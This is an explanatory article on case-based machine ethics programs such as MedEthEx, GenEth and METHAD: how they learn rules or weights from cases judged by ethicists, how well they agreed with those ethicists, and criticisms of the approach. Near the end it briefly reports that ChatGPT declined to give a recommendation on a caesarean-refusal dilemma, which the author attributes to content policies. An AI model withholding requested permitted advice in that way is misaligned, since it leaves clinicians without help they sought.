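# Case-based machine ethics systems: handling justice, eliciting case details and explaining advice

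## What is a case-based ethics system?

A case-based ethics system is a computer program that advises a person on a moral dilemma by drawing on earlier dilemmas that people have already judged. Researchers have been building such programs since the 1990s, mostly for professions where hard decisions recur, such as medicine and engineering. They are part of machine ethics, the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build moral considerations into what computers do. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists several research goals: telling ethical conduct from unethical, choosing the most ethical option in a situation, and advising people or imitating how they decide. Case-based ethics systems mostly advise, leaving the decision to the doctor, engineer or ethics committee that consults them.

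In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) give an example of an ethical dilemma. A patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses to take it because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. He is an adult and competent to make decisions about his care. His doctor can accept the refusal as final or try again to change his mind, but cannot force him to take the drug.

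Anderson and colleagues hold that the doctor should accept the refusal, even though the patient will probably die, because the decision concerns his own body and he has made it autonomously. By their definition, the decision is autonomous because he understands his condition and what is likely to happen without treatment, no external factor such as a relative's pressure or a lack of money is pushing him into it, and no internal factor such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear that will likely pass is distorting it.

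Another patient in the same article has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. Anderson and colleagues want the doctor to try again to change his mind. Less is at stake than in the antibiotic case (a few months of life rather than a cure), but they reach the opposite verdict because this patient's refusal rests on a mistake.

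A program that advised on these two patients would need the facts that determine the verdicts. A medical chart may well not include why the patient is refusing, so somebody would have to find out. The program would also need a way to represent what matters morally in those facts, and a way to decide when one consideration favours accepting the refusal and another favours a second attempt. Because there is no direct measure of whether a decision is right, it would need people's verdicts to learn from or compare with. It would also need to explain its advice, since a doctor who is about to let a patient die would reasonably want to hear reasons.

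### Cases and case-based reasoning

In this field, a case is a description of a dilemma and its possible actions. If someone has judged the case, it also includes the action they considered right. A case base is the collection of judged cases that a system draws on.

Case-based reasoning is a general technique used far outside ethics. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe it as solving a new problem by remembering a similar one and reusing what one knows about it. In one of their examples, a physician sees a patient, remembers a similar one treated two weeks earlier, and uses the diagnosis and treatment that worked then as a guide. They divide the process into four steps. The program retrieves the most similar past case or cases, reuses their solution for the new problem, revises that solution after testing it, and retains whatever looks useful for next time. Given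 the antibiotic dilemma, such a program might retrieve an earlier patient who refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds, propose the same answer, let an ethicist correct it, and store the result.

The revision step is difficult in ethics. Aamodt and Plaza mention two ways of testing a proposed solution: applying it in the real world or having a teacher evaluate it. Real-world testing often exposes a wrong diagnosis, because the patient fails to recover, but it may never expose a wrong moral verdict. An ethics program therefore has to rely on a teacher, and it is hard to see how its advice could be better founded than its teachers' judgements.

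### What the systems borrow from moral philosophy

Much of the work starts from a theory of duties that can override one another. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, objected to theories that derive every obligation from a single principle, such as producing as much good as possible. Ross argued that someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose may break the promise to prevent a serious accident, but that the promise still has moral weight. If keeping it and helping a stranger would produce equal amounts of good, one should keep it, and a theory based only on the good produced cannot explain why.

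Ross called such obligations prima facie duties. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a given case. He listed seven: fidelity (keeping promises and telling the truth), reparation for wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice (which he tied to people getting the happiness they merit), beneficence (doing good to others), self-improvement, and nonmaleficence (not injuring others). He thought nonmaleficence was more binding than beneficence. He did not claim the list was complete or final.

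Ross had no formula for telling which duty is stronger. He thought one should study the situation as fully as one can and form a considered opinion, though "it is never more" than an opinion. He replied to critics who found this unsatisfying that his rivals had the same problem, since anybody who has to choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also relies on opinion. Anderson and colleagues accept the duties but not the reliance on intuition, which they think would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They use machine learning to look for a decision procedure, a definite method that takes the duties involved in a case and returns the right action.

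For medicine, Anderson and colleagues use a shorter list, the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice. Ross's list includes all of these except respect for autonomy, which Anderson and colleagues connect with the move away from paternalism and towards giving patients a more active role in their own care. The four principles work like prima facie duties, and they too come without a decision procedure. In the antibiotic case, nonmaleficence and beneficence favour trying again to persuade the patient, while respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal. Counting principles would favour trying again by two to one, which Anderson and colleagues consider the wrong answer.

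Casuistry starts from cases rather than principles. It settles a new case by comparing it with cases whose answer people agree on and asking which of them it resembles in the respects that matter. The method flourished in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, then fell into such disrepute that "casuistry" came to mean clever excuses. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with a United States commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s, where they noticed that members could often agree about particular cases while disagreeing about the principles behind their answers.

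Suppose a third patient refuses the life-saving antibiotic because a neighbour has told him it is poisonous. Like the religious patient, he stands to lose his life, but his reason for refusing is closer to that of the man who denies his cancer. A casuist has to argue about which resemblance matters more. Here it is probably the second, since the religious patient's refusal was acceptable only because he knew what he was refusing.

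Reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed, treats both principles and judgements about cases as open to revision. One starts with considered judgements, which are those of a person who is reasonably well informed, is not scared or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. One then looks for principles that fit and explain these judgements, and revises principles or judgements until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, one fits principles to the initial judgements and barely changes them. In the wide version, one considers many rival principles and the arguments for them, and may give up any judgement. Most philosophers who endorse the method mean the wide version.

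Anderson and colleagues say they essentially adopt Rawls's approach. They collect dilemmas on which ethicists agree, have a program abstract a principle from them, test the principle on further cases, and refine it where it goes wrong. This looks closer to the narrow version, because when the principle and the ethicists disagree, the principle changes. Any error the ethicists share would therefore pass into the program. A person can meet all of Rawls's conditions for considered judgement and still be confidently mistaken. The approach still appeals to researchers. *Computational ethics*, a 2022 review article, puts a computational version of reflective equilibrium at the centre of its research framework.

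### Two families of system

Some programs learn a general rule from dilemmas that have already been judged, then apply it to new ones. The best-known example is MedEthEx, a medical ethics program that the Andersons and Armen presented in 2006. It advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It learns its rule through inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules from positive and negative examples.

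Other programs retrieve and compare past cases but leave the verdict to the user. Bruce McLaren built two of the early ones, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO. Truth-Teller, which he and Kevin Ashley presented in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995), compares pairs of dilemmas. SIROCCO finds principles and past cases that bear on a new problem in professional ethics. Wallach (2007), in a talk that discussed them alongside MedEthEx, pointed out that neither makes an ethical recommendation and likened their output to the preparatory work of a lawyer, or of somebody researching possible liability in an engineering matter.

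The comparison with law has a historical basis. Lawyers reason from precedents, which are past decisions that later decisions are expected to follow or distinguish. Aamodt and Plaza describe how Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts used precedents to interpret a dispute and to produce and assess arguments for both parties, whereas other case-based programs looked for a single answer. That work led to HYPO, a legal reasoning program that Ashley wrote about some years before Truth-Teller. New systems that retrieve cases are still being developed. In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) present a tool that uses large language models to help professional ethics committees compare a new situation with earlier decisions, and name SIROCCO and MedEthEx as predecessors. In a June 2026 dissertation, Rauch describes the purpose as serving both automated retrieval of precedents and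 human deliberation.

Strictly speaking, only the retrieving programs do case-based reasoning. Zhong and colleagues list case-based reasoning and inductive logic programming as separate techniques. Aamodt and Plaza expect a typical case to be fairly rich and have some internal structure, so they would not count a labelled row of values as one. But MedEthEx and related programs get all their moral guidance about conflicts between duties from judged cases, so they depend on the quality of those cases as much as the retrieving programs do.

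### Should a program give the verdict?

The two families reflect a disagreement about ethics. McLaren held that the domain is too ill-defined for a program to decide what is right. He set out the difficulties in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2006), which became a chapter in a 2011 book on machine ethics. Ethical principles are abstract and hard to apply by formal deduction. Philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and every candidate needs simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation before a computer can use it. The beliefs people bring to ethical decisions also vary widely and are often intertwined with religion.

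McLaren had developed the point about deduction earlier, in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003), which located the problem in a gap between principles, which are open-textured (they have no sharp boundaries), and concrete facts. For example, an engineer's duty to put public safety first does not specify how large or how likely a danger must be before the engineer has to report it. Experts bridge this gap case by case, linking a principle to particular facts when they explain a decision. Together, these links form what McLaren calls an extensional definition, i.e. a definition by instances. If that is right, a program that reduces the cases to a rule risks losing part of what the principles mean. McLaren's experiments support a narrower claim, that such links help a program predict which principles and past cases are relevant to a new one. They did not test whether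 a program could also reach sound verdicts.

In the MedEthEx paper, the Andersons and Armen replied that some areas of ethics are better defined than others, and that one can define a restricted domain with clear cases. They chose medicine partly because, as they explain in the companion article, biomedical ethicists agree more than ethicists in other applied fields do, and health workers will likely have the information needed to judge whether a duty is involved and how strongly. They conceded that a system can learn a principle only to the extent that experts agree about particular dilemmas, but where experts disagree, an advisory system can hand the decision back to its user. This was one reason they started with advisers and left machines that act on their own for later. They also expected the public to accept an adviser more easily, and noted that an adviser can ask a person for information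 that a program has trouble gathering by itself.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, since neither expects a program to settle questions that divide ethicists. They disagree about whether a rule learned from clear cases should be trusted on cases nobody has judged yet, which can be at least partly tested. The Andersons and Armen seem right that a narrow domain makes the problem more tractable. But McLaren's gap between principle and fact remains even there, and it now arises when the user describes the case. Before MedEthEx can apply its rule, somebody has to decide whether a refusal is "fully autonomous", which is a very open-textured phrase. A believer might sincerely reject medicine and also have a family that would shun him for taking it. He would be acting both on a long-standing faith and under outside pressure, and the program depends on the doctor to say which counts.

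### The three extensions named in 2006

MedEthEx handled one type of dilemma with two possible actions, and the Andersons and Armen ended their 2006 paper on it by naming three extensions it still needed.

Anderson and colleagues wanted their program to handle dilemmas involving justice. MedEthEx used only three of the four principles, leaving out justice, because a single patient's refusal of treatment raises no question about who should get what. Suppose the hospital has one course of the antibiotic left and two infected patients who both want it. The doctor now faces a justice dilemma, which is a dilemma about how to divide benefits, burdens or chances among several people. Each patient is a claimant, a person with a claim to a share. In the companion article, Anderson and colleagues wondered how far bioethicists would agree about such cases. They knew that ethicists in other domains disagree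 about what is just, but thought bioethicists might not. Their method depends on such agreement, because the program can learn only from agreed verdicts.

They also wanted an interface that draws more detailed knowledge of a case from its user. Elicitation means using questions to draw facts, degrees or judgements out of a person. It seems to matter in the case of the believer with the disapproving family, because two doctors who describe him differently could get opposite advice from the same rule. Better questions might bring their descriptions together, if the doctors can answer such questions consistently.

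Finally, they wanted the system to explain its advice. A doctor who is told only "accept the refusal" cannot tell whether the program took the patient's reasons into account or missed something any colleague would have caught. An explanation helps only if it is faithful, meaning it states what actually produced the output. A plausible reason that played no part in the result could persuade the doctor to follow bad advice.

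## How does a system learn a decision procedure from judged cases?

MedEthEx learns from a few patient cases that ethicists have already judged. Before it can compare the cases, someone has to describe them in numbers by giving each duty a duty value for each possible action. Duty values are whole numbers from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction), and 0 means the action neither satisfies nor violates the duty.

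Anderson and colleagues define the scores for cases in which a patient refuses treatment. An action gets −2 for nonmaleficence if it will probably lead to severe harm that the doctor could have prevented, −1 if the preventable harm is milder, +1 if it will probably prevent some harm, and +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence follows the same pattern for improvements in the patient's quality of life. Respect for autonomy takes only three values. Trying again to change the patient's mind gets −1. Accepting the refusal gets +2 if the doctor believes the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if not.

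This leaves 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, because the harm at stake is none, some or severe, the benefit is none, some or large, and the refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous. The numbers leave out everything else about the patient, so the man who refuses an antibiotic because of his religion gets the same numbers as someone who refuses it after long and well-informed reflection on how he wants to die.

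### The training cases

The religious patient and the man who denies his cancer are both training cases. A third patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a drug that could only ease some of his symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. So little is at stake that the doctor should accept his misinformed decision.

The fourth patient has a very large noncancerous growth on his face, which has harmed his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor thinks that the growth has made him depressed and that the operation could vastly improve his life. The doctor should try again to change his mind. Anderson and colleagues took their verdicts from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their own team.

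In the table, each triple gives the values for nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, in that order. The last column gives the duty differentials, which are the right action's values minus the other action's.

| Training case | Try again | Accept | Right action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic, religious refusal | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
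| 2. Virus, false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| 3. Cancer, denial | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4. Facial growth, resignation | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The Andersons and Armen's conference paper on MedEthEx has five training cases. Their companion article omits the first, leaving these four, which it renumbers. One clause of the rule it prints also differs slightly from the conference version.

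### From four cases to a rule

The program learns a relation, *supersedes*(Action1, Action2), which is true when Action1 is ethically preferable to Action2. Each judged case provides a true example and a false one, because swapping the two actions reverses the signs of the differentials and makes the statement false. The antibiotic case provides a true example with differentials (−4, −4, +3) and a false example with (+4, +4, −3). The program then looks for a rule that covers all the true examples and none of the false ones.

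The rule consists of clauses, and an action is preferable if it satisfies at least one of them. Each clause sets a lower bound for each differential. A positive bound requires the duty to favour Action1 by at least that much. A negative bound allows the duty to favour Action2 by a limited amount. A bound of −4 has no effect, since no differential can be lower.

For cases 1 and 2, the program could always choose the action that respects autonomy more, because in both cases that means accepting the refusal, as the doctor should. Under that rule, doctors would never try again. But in case 3 the doctor should try again, even though autonomy favours accepting the cancer patient's refusal by 2, the same amount as for the patient with the virus. The rule therefore has to take account of harm, and because case 4 involves no harm, it has to take account of benefit as well.

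With all four cases, the program arrives at four clauses. $\Delta_N$, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_A$ stand for the differentials for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy.

| Clause | In words | Case that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_A \ge 3$ | Autonomy favours the action by at least 3 | 1 |
| $\Delta_N \ge -1$ and $\Delta_B \ge -3$ and $\Delta_A \ge -1$ | Nonmaleficence and autonomy each count against the action by at most 1, and beneficence by at most 3 | 2 |
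| $\Delta_N \ge 1$ and $\Delta_A \ge -2$ | Nonmaleficence favours the action by at least 1, and autonomy counts against it by at most 2 | 3 |
| $\Delta_B \ge 3$ and $\Delta_A \ge -2$ | Beneficence favours the action by at least 3, and autonomy counts against it by at most 2 | 4 |

Every bound in the table excludes some counterexample. In the clause for the patient with the virus, the bound on nonmaleficence excludes the cancer patient's refusal, which has differentials of (−2, −2, +2), and the bound on beneficence excludes the case of the patient with the facial growth, at (0, −4, +2). Where no counterexample requires a tighter bound, the program leaves it as loose as it can, and Anderson and colleagues describe the resulting space as somewhat speculative. The program treats untested cases in that space as correct until someone supplies a counterexample.

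In ordinary language, the rule is that the doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise the doctor should accept. The doctor should therefore accept in all nine combinations where the refusal is fully autonomous and in two of the other nine. In the remaining seven, the doctor should try again.

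Four cases were enough to settle the other fourteen, which Anderson and colleagues take as support for their method. But eight of the fourteen follow from the antibiotic case by common sense. If autonomy should prevail when a life is at stake, it should presumably prevail when less is at stake.

Anderson and colleagues also think the rule supports Ross's view that nonmaleficence is more binding than beneficence, since any harm justifies a second attempt, but a loss of benefit does so only if it is large. The four training cases don't establish this. A rule that treated harm and benefit as equally important, and recommended a second attempt whenever the two differentials added up to 4 or more and the refusal was not fully autonomous, would also fit all four. The two rules give different answers for a patient who faces some harm but no loss of benefit, and none of the four cases involves such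 a patient. The program's rule recommends a second attempt for that patient because the program favors clauses that constrain as few duties as possible. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and note that other ways of dividing up the space would also fit.

### Why not just weigh the duties?

A simpler program would give each duty a weight and add up the results. Anderson and colleagues say that weights cannot capture how the duties interact, and one can check this on their own cases. Let $n$, $b$ and $a$ be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. To get the antibiotic case right, the program needs $3a > 4n + 4b$. To get the cancer case right, it needs $2n + 2b > 2a$, so $n + b > a$. Together these give $3a > 4a$, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. (Cases 2 and 4 rule out a negative one.)

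However, the result depends on the scale. If the autonomy differential for a fully autonomous refusal were 7 rather than 3, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would reproduce the rule's answers in all 18 combinations. Nobody measured the distance between a fully autonomous refusal and a partly autonomous one, so 7 is as legitimate as 3. This seems to strengthen the case for clauses made of thresholds, which need only the order of the values to be right.

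The rule has a more serious limit outside the dilemma it came from. When a patient refuses beneficial treatment, harm and benefit never conflict, because both favour trying again. They do conflict when an operation would greatly improve a patient's life but cause some harm. If the patient has no preference, nonmaleficence favours not operating by 2, beneficence favours operating by 4, and autonomy favours neither. The clause from the cancer case then makes not operating preferable, while the clause from the facial growth case makes operating preferable. The rule ranks each action above the other, which gives the doctor no usable advice. Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether the rule would work in other dilemmas with the same three duties, and at least in this one it would need more training cases.

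### GenEth: learning the duties as well

Anderson and Anderson (2014) generalised the method in GenEth, a program that doesn't need a fixed list of duties. Ethicists use it to work out a principle for a new kind of dilemma, and it has no built-in knowledge of what matters in that dilemma. The ethicist enters a case, says which action is right, and names the ethically relevant features of each action and their degree. The program then infers a duty to maximise each feature present in the right action and a duty to minimise each feature present in the wrong one.

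GenEth stores a case as a tuple (an ordered list) of duty differentials. A principle is a set of alternatives, each with one lower bound per duty:

$$p(a_1, a_2) \leftarrow (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,1} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_n \ge v_{n,1}) \vee \dots \vee (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,m} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_n \ge v_{n,m})$$

Here $p(a_1, a_2)$ is true if action $a_1$ is preferable to $a_2$, each $\Delta d_i$ is the differential for one duty, and each $v_{i,j}$ is the lower bound for that duty in one alternative. MedEthEx's rule has the same form, with three duties and four alternatives.

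Anderson and Anderson illustrate the learning with a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, so the car should leave the driver in control. In another, the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, so the car should take over. The relevant features are preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The right action's differentials for these features, in that order, are (0, 0, 2) in the first case and (0, 2, −2) in the second.

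GenEth begins with the bounds (−2, −2, −2), which are so low that every action counts as preferable to every other. After the driver who avoids the object, it has one counterexample, (0, 0, −2), and raises the bound on autonomy to −1 to exclude it. The principle is now that an action is preferable unless autonomy counts against it by 2. The drifting driver contradicts this, because taking control is right even though autonomy counts against it by exactly 2. No single set of bounds of this kind fits both cases, so the program adds an alternative, and the principle becomes

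$$(\Delta_{\text{lane}} \ge -1 \wedge \Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \ge -1) \vee (\Delta_{\text{lane}} \ge 1).$$

If one action keeps the car in its lane better than the other, that action is preferable. If they are equal, the action that better respects the driver's autonomy is preferable. After four more cases, the principle has five alternatives. One of them permits the car to stop a driver from speeding, provided that this does not increase an imminent danger to somebody, such as a passenger being rushed to hospital.

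The ethicist may also enter two cases with identical values and opposite verdicts. GenEth detects the contradiction, and if both verdicts are correct, the ethicist must either name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. This improves on MedEthEx, whose three duties and their ranges were fixed beforehand. It also partly answers McLaren's worry that rules lose the detail of cases, since a neglected detail can become a new feature, but only if someone enters a pair of cases that exposes the omission.

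### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Ethicists and the program answer the same questions about what to do, and the program passes if enough of its answers match theirs. The test had 28 questions from four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took part, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. On every question, most of the five gave the same answer as the program.

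This is weaker evidence than it looks. About 60% of the questions repeated cases on which Anderson and Anderson had trained the program, and they report no separate figure for the rest. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. Without that person, the agreement is 95 of 112, or 85%, and the lowest rate among the other four was 75%. Since GenEth's dilemmas have two possible actions, random answers would match the program's about half the time.

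The most contested questions were about refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for, so the disagreement matters for a medical adviser. Anderson and Anderson were more interested in autonomous machines, which they observe are less likely to work in so sensitive an area. They also expect agreement to rise if the questions point more clearly to the relevant features. That may be true, but this wording would give ethicists part of the program's analysis along with the facts. The test would then be better at checking how the program combines the features than whether it has the right ones.

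### METHAD: degrees instead of clauses

Clauses become unwieldy when many facts interact. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022), Meier, Hein and colleagues describe METHAD, a program meant to advise on a much wider range of medical dilemmas, including consent by minors, requests for futile treatment and decisions to withdraw life support. They thought strict rules would be too numerous and convoluted for this, and a true-or-false answer too crude for the discussions clinical ethicists have. METHAD instead gives a number between 0 (strongly against a medical intervention) and 1 (strongly in favour). It covers autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence but, like MedEthEx, not justice.

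METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 named concepts, or nodes, joined by 54 weighted links. Some nodes hold facts about the case, such as whether the patient has the capacity to decide. Others stand for principles, and one holds the recommendation. A positive link, such as the one from decisional capacity to autonomy, raises the value of the node it leads to, and a negative link lowers it.

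At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that lead to it, each multiplied by the weight of its link, and an S-shaped function converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Meier and colleagues describe this in words, which in symbols come to

$$a_j(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i(t)\Big)$$

where $a_i(t)$ is the value of node $i$ at step $t$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from node $i$ to node $j$, and $f$ is the S-shaped function. A common choice for $f$ is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. To take an invented example, suppose a patient has full capacity (1) and is an adult (1), and that these facts lead to the autonomy node with weights of 0.8 and 0.5. The sum is 1.3, and the autonomy node gets a value of about 0.79. It passes this on to the nodes it influences, and the process repeats until the values settle.

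When a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment, METHAD's output first rises steeply because the medical benefit is very large. It then falls as the patient's capacity to decide takes effect, and ends up against treatment.

The ethicists on the team helped decide which concepts to include and how to link them. To find the weights, the team used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose outputs come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them into new sets and occasionally makes a random change. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) describes a standard version, which Stach and colleagues introduced in 2005. This version starts with 100 random sets, gives better sets a higher chance of contributing to the next generation, and stops after at most 100,000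 generations. METHAD's settings may differ.

METHAD's training answers came from published collections of medical ethics cases. Meier and colleagues had also considered court rulings and surveys of the public. They decided against rulings because what is legal is not always ethical, and against surveys because they cannot convey enough detail. Many of the published cases already had a preferred solution. For the others, the ethicists on the team supplied their prediction of what a clinical ethics committee would decide.

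The team also added copies of cases with one fact changed in each, so that the program could learn which facts affect the verdict. This is a standard machine learning technique, and it resembles a casuist asking whether the verdict would change if the patient were a year older.

### How well METHAD matched the ethicists

The database had 69 cases. Meier and colleagues trained the program on two thirds of them and tested it on the rest. They did this three times, dividing the cases differently each time. Because the genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten versions for each division and averaged the results. Any output of at least 0.5 counted as a recommendation to intervene. METHAD's recommendations matched the ethicists' in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases.

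| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
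| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The gap between training and testing is unsurprising. Each version learned from 46 cases, two thirds of the 69, and had more links than that to weight. A program can then fit its training cases closely without learning much that applies to others. The figures for single types rest on too few cases for the differences to mean much, although 60% for futile treatment is poor for a question that ethics committees often face. Meier and colleagues say that the program would need hundreds more cases, and they present the results as a proof of concept. The technical companion paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), describes the match with the ethicists as fairly good.

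METHAD's most instructive error was to favour treatment too strongly when competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, as in the textbook example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Its output in favour of treating such patients was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer. In most training cases, a treatment with large benefits and few risks was the right choice, and too few cases showed that a competent patient's refusal takes priority over the benefits. The team added more variants in which autonomy is the deciding factor, and the output improved.

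MedEthEx cannot make this mistake once the user has described the refusal as fully autonomous, because its clause from the antibiotic case applies however much harm or benefit is on the other side. METHAD has no such clause, so it has to learn from examples that one consideration can outweigh all the others combined, and it may not generalize this to patients unlike those in the examples. Graded outputs are useful for borderline cases, but a competent adult's right to refuse treatment is not borderline, and a designer could have added it as a strict rule.

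Refusal of treatment had the highest test score, 92%, but the added variants make this figure hard to interpret. Meier and colleagues made sure that each type of case had the same share in the training and test sets, but they do not state whether they kept all variants of one patient in the same set. If they did not, the program was tested on near-copies of its training cases, and both the 92% and the overall 75% would be too high.

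### Does learning from ethicists justify the advice?

All three programs reproduce the judgements of the people who trained them. Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) objected to this in the Andersons' work. They wrote that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments show irrelevant circumstances can sway people's moral intuitions. They doubted that professional ethicists do better. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite for this compares ethicists' behaviour with their stated beliefs, so it is only indirect evidence. They also pointed out that a program trained on agreed cases is no help where ethicists disagree, which is where people might most want help.

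The Andersons had defended their reliance on ethicists some years earlier. Hooker and Kim quote them as believing in "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they describe their method as inspired by Rawls's reflective equilibrium, so they do not accept each intuition without examining it. Where ethicists disagree, an advisory system can leave the decision to the doctor, but a self-driving car does not have that option.

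Hooker and Kim seem right that agreement among ethicists falls short of justification, since the Andersons' method would not catch an error that all their ethicists share. Their alternative, which may or may not be better, is to derive ethical rules from the requirement that a person's reasons for acting be consistent. For example, a person who lies for convenience must accept that everyone with the same reason may lie, but then nobody would believe the lies and the person would no longer have a reason to lie. They also hold that an action violates someone's autonomy if it interferes with what that person has coherently planned to do, generally through coercion, injury, suppression of their rational faculties or death.

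A second attempt to persuade the patient who refuses the antibiotic for religious reasons does not seem to violate his autonomy on Hooker and Kim's definition, because it neither coerces nor injures him and leaves him free to carry out his plan of not taking the drug. They also require people to choose, among the permissible actions, one that they can rationally believe does the most good, and a conversation that might save his life would probably qualify. Under their theory, the right choice would then be to try again, which is the opposite of the Andersons' verdict.

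Some readers will think that Hooker and Kim's theory gives the right answer about this patient, since one more conversation is a small imposition. Others will think that its definition of autonomy must be too narrow if it allows pressing him again. Both groups would be judging the theory by its verdict on a case, which Hooker and Kim want to avoid, though doing so is hard.

Their other objection is less successful. They imagine a company that has a manager imprisoned on false testimony to please its shareholders, and argue that the Andersons' program would need an ever larger penalty for violating the manager's autonomy as the number of shareholders grew. This would be a problem for a program that added up scores, but under MedEthEx's rule, a large enough difference in autonomy decides the case regardless of the benefit on the other side.

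### The response to METHAD

METHAD's creators claim less for its answers. They want to replicate what ethics committees would recommend, and they say that the committees' decisions are not objectively right. A hospital might find this useful for the same reason it finds the committees useful, even if nobody can show that the committees are right.

*METHAD*, the project page by Meier, Hein and colleagues, lists 26 authors or groups of authors who have commented on the project. The team replied to some of them in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022). According to the paper's abstract on PhilArchive, part of the criticism concerned how the team had developed the program. The reply also discusses whether applying machine intelligence to ethical decisions is desirable at all.

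Meier and colleagues had already raised several objections of both kinds in the original article. One is that the four principles leave out much of morality, and that some cases call for casuistry or attention to the patient's story. They accept this and would restrict METHAD to situations where its users consider the principles appropriate. Another is that the program may lack a fact that matters. Without information about quality of life, for example, it would learn to recommend an extra year of life even if it brought excruciating pain. They reply that users can add and change nodes, and that only larger trials will show which facts are missing. They also ask whether empathy, rather than calculation, should guide such decisions. They leave this open but expect programs like METHAD to support human judgement for the foreseeable future, perhaps in teaching or giving informal guidance on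 cases too minor for a committee.

### METHAD and ChatGPT

METHAD appeared eight months before ChatGPT. A hospital can use ChatGPT to discuss a medical dilemma without first training it on judged cases. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares the two systems. The evidence about ChatGPT comes from a test published by Rahimzadeh and colleagues in 2023. They described a woman in labour, 36 weeks pregnant, who refuses a caesarean section although a complication could endanger her and the baby.

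ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles. Meier thinks it handled beneficence and justice well but repeatedly confused what the patient wanted with what was medically indicated. It also treated overriding her wishes for her own sake as the same as overriding them for the baby's sake. Meier considers this a grave mistake, because only the danger to the baby could justify overriding a competent refusal. METHAD's worst early errors also involved competent refusals, although the two systems work very differently.

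METHAD takes up to twenty values and returns a number, whereas ChatGPT takes a written description and returns a written answer. METHAD always makes a recommendation, but ChatGPT declined to choose in the caesarean case. Meier attributes such refusals to the content policies that companies impose on their chatbots. Ethicists can inspect METHAD's weights and compare them with their own views. ChatGPT gives reasons, but these may not be what produced its answer. Meier's ideal tool would combine a definite recommendation with a justification in words.

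Meier does not claim to have measured which system gives better advice. The article does not report testing METHAD and ChatGPT on the same cases, and its discussion of ChatGPT's mistakes focuses on one dilemma and a 2023 model. Meier warns that later models may not share one model's faults, so the comparison is weak evidence about the chatbots a doctor could consult in 2026. Meier would also leave real decisions to people for now, and says clinical use would require much higher agreement than METHAD's 75%.

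## How does a system find and compare relevant past cases?

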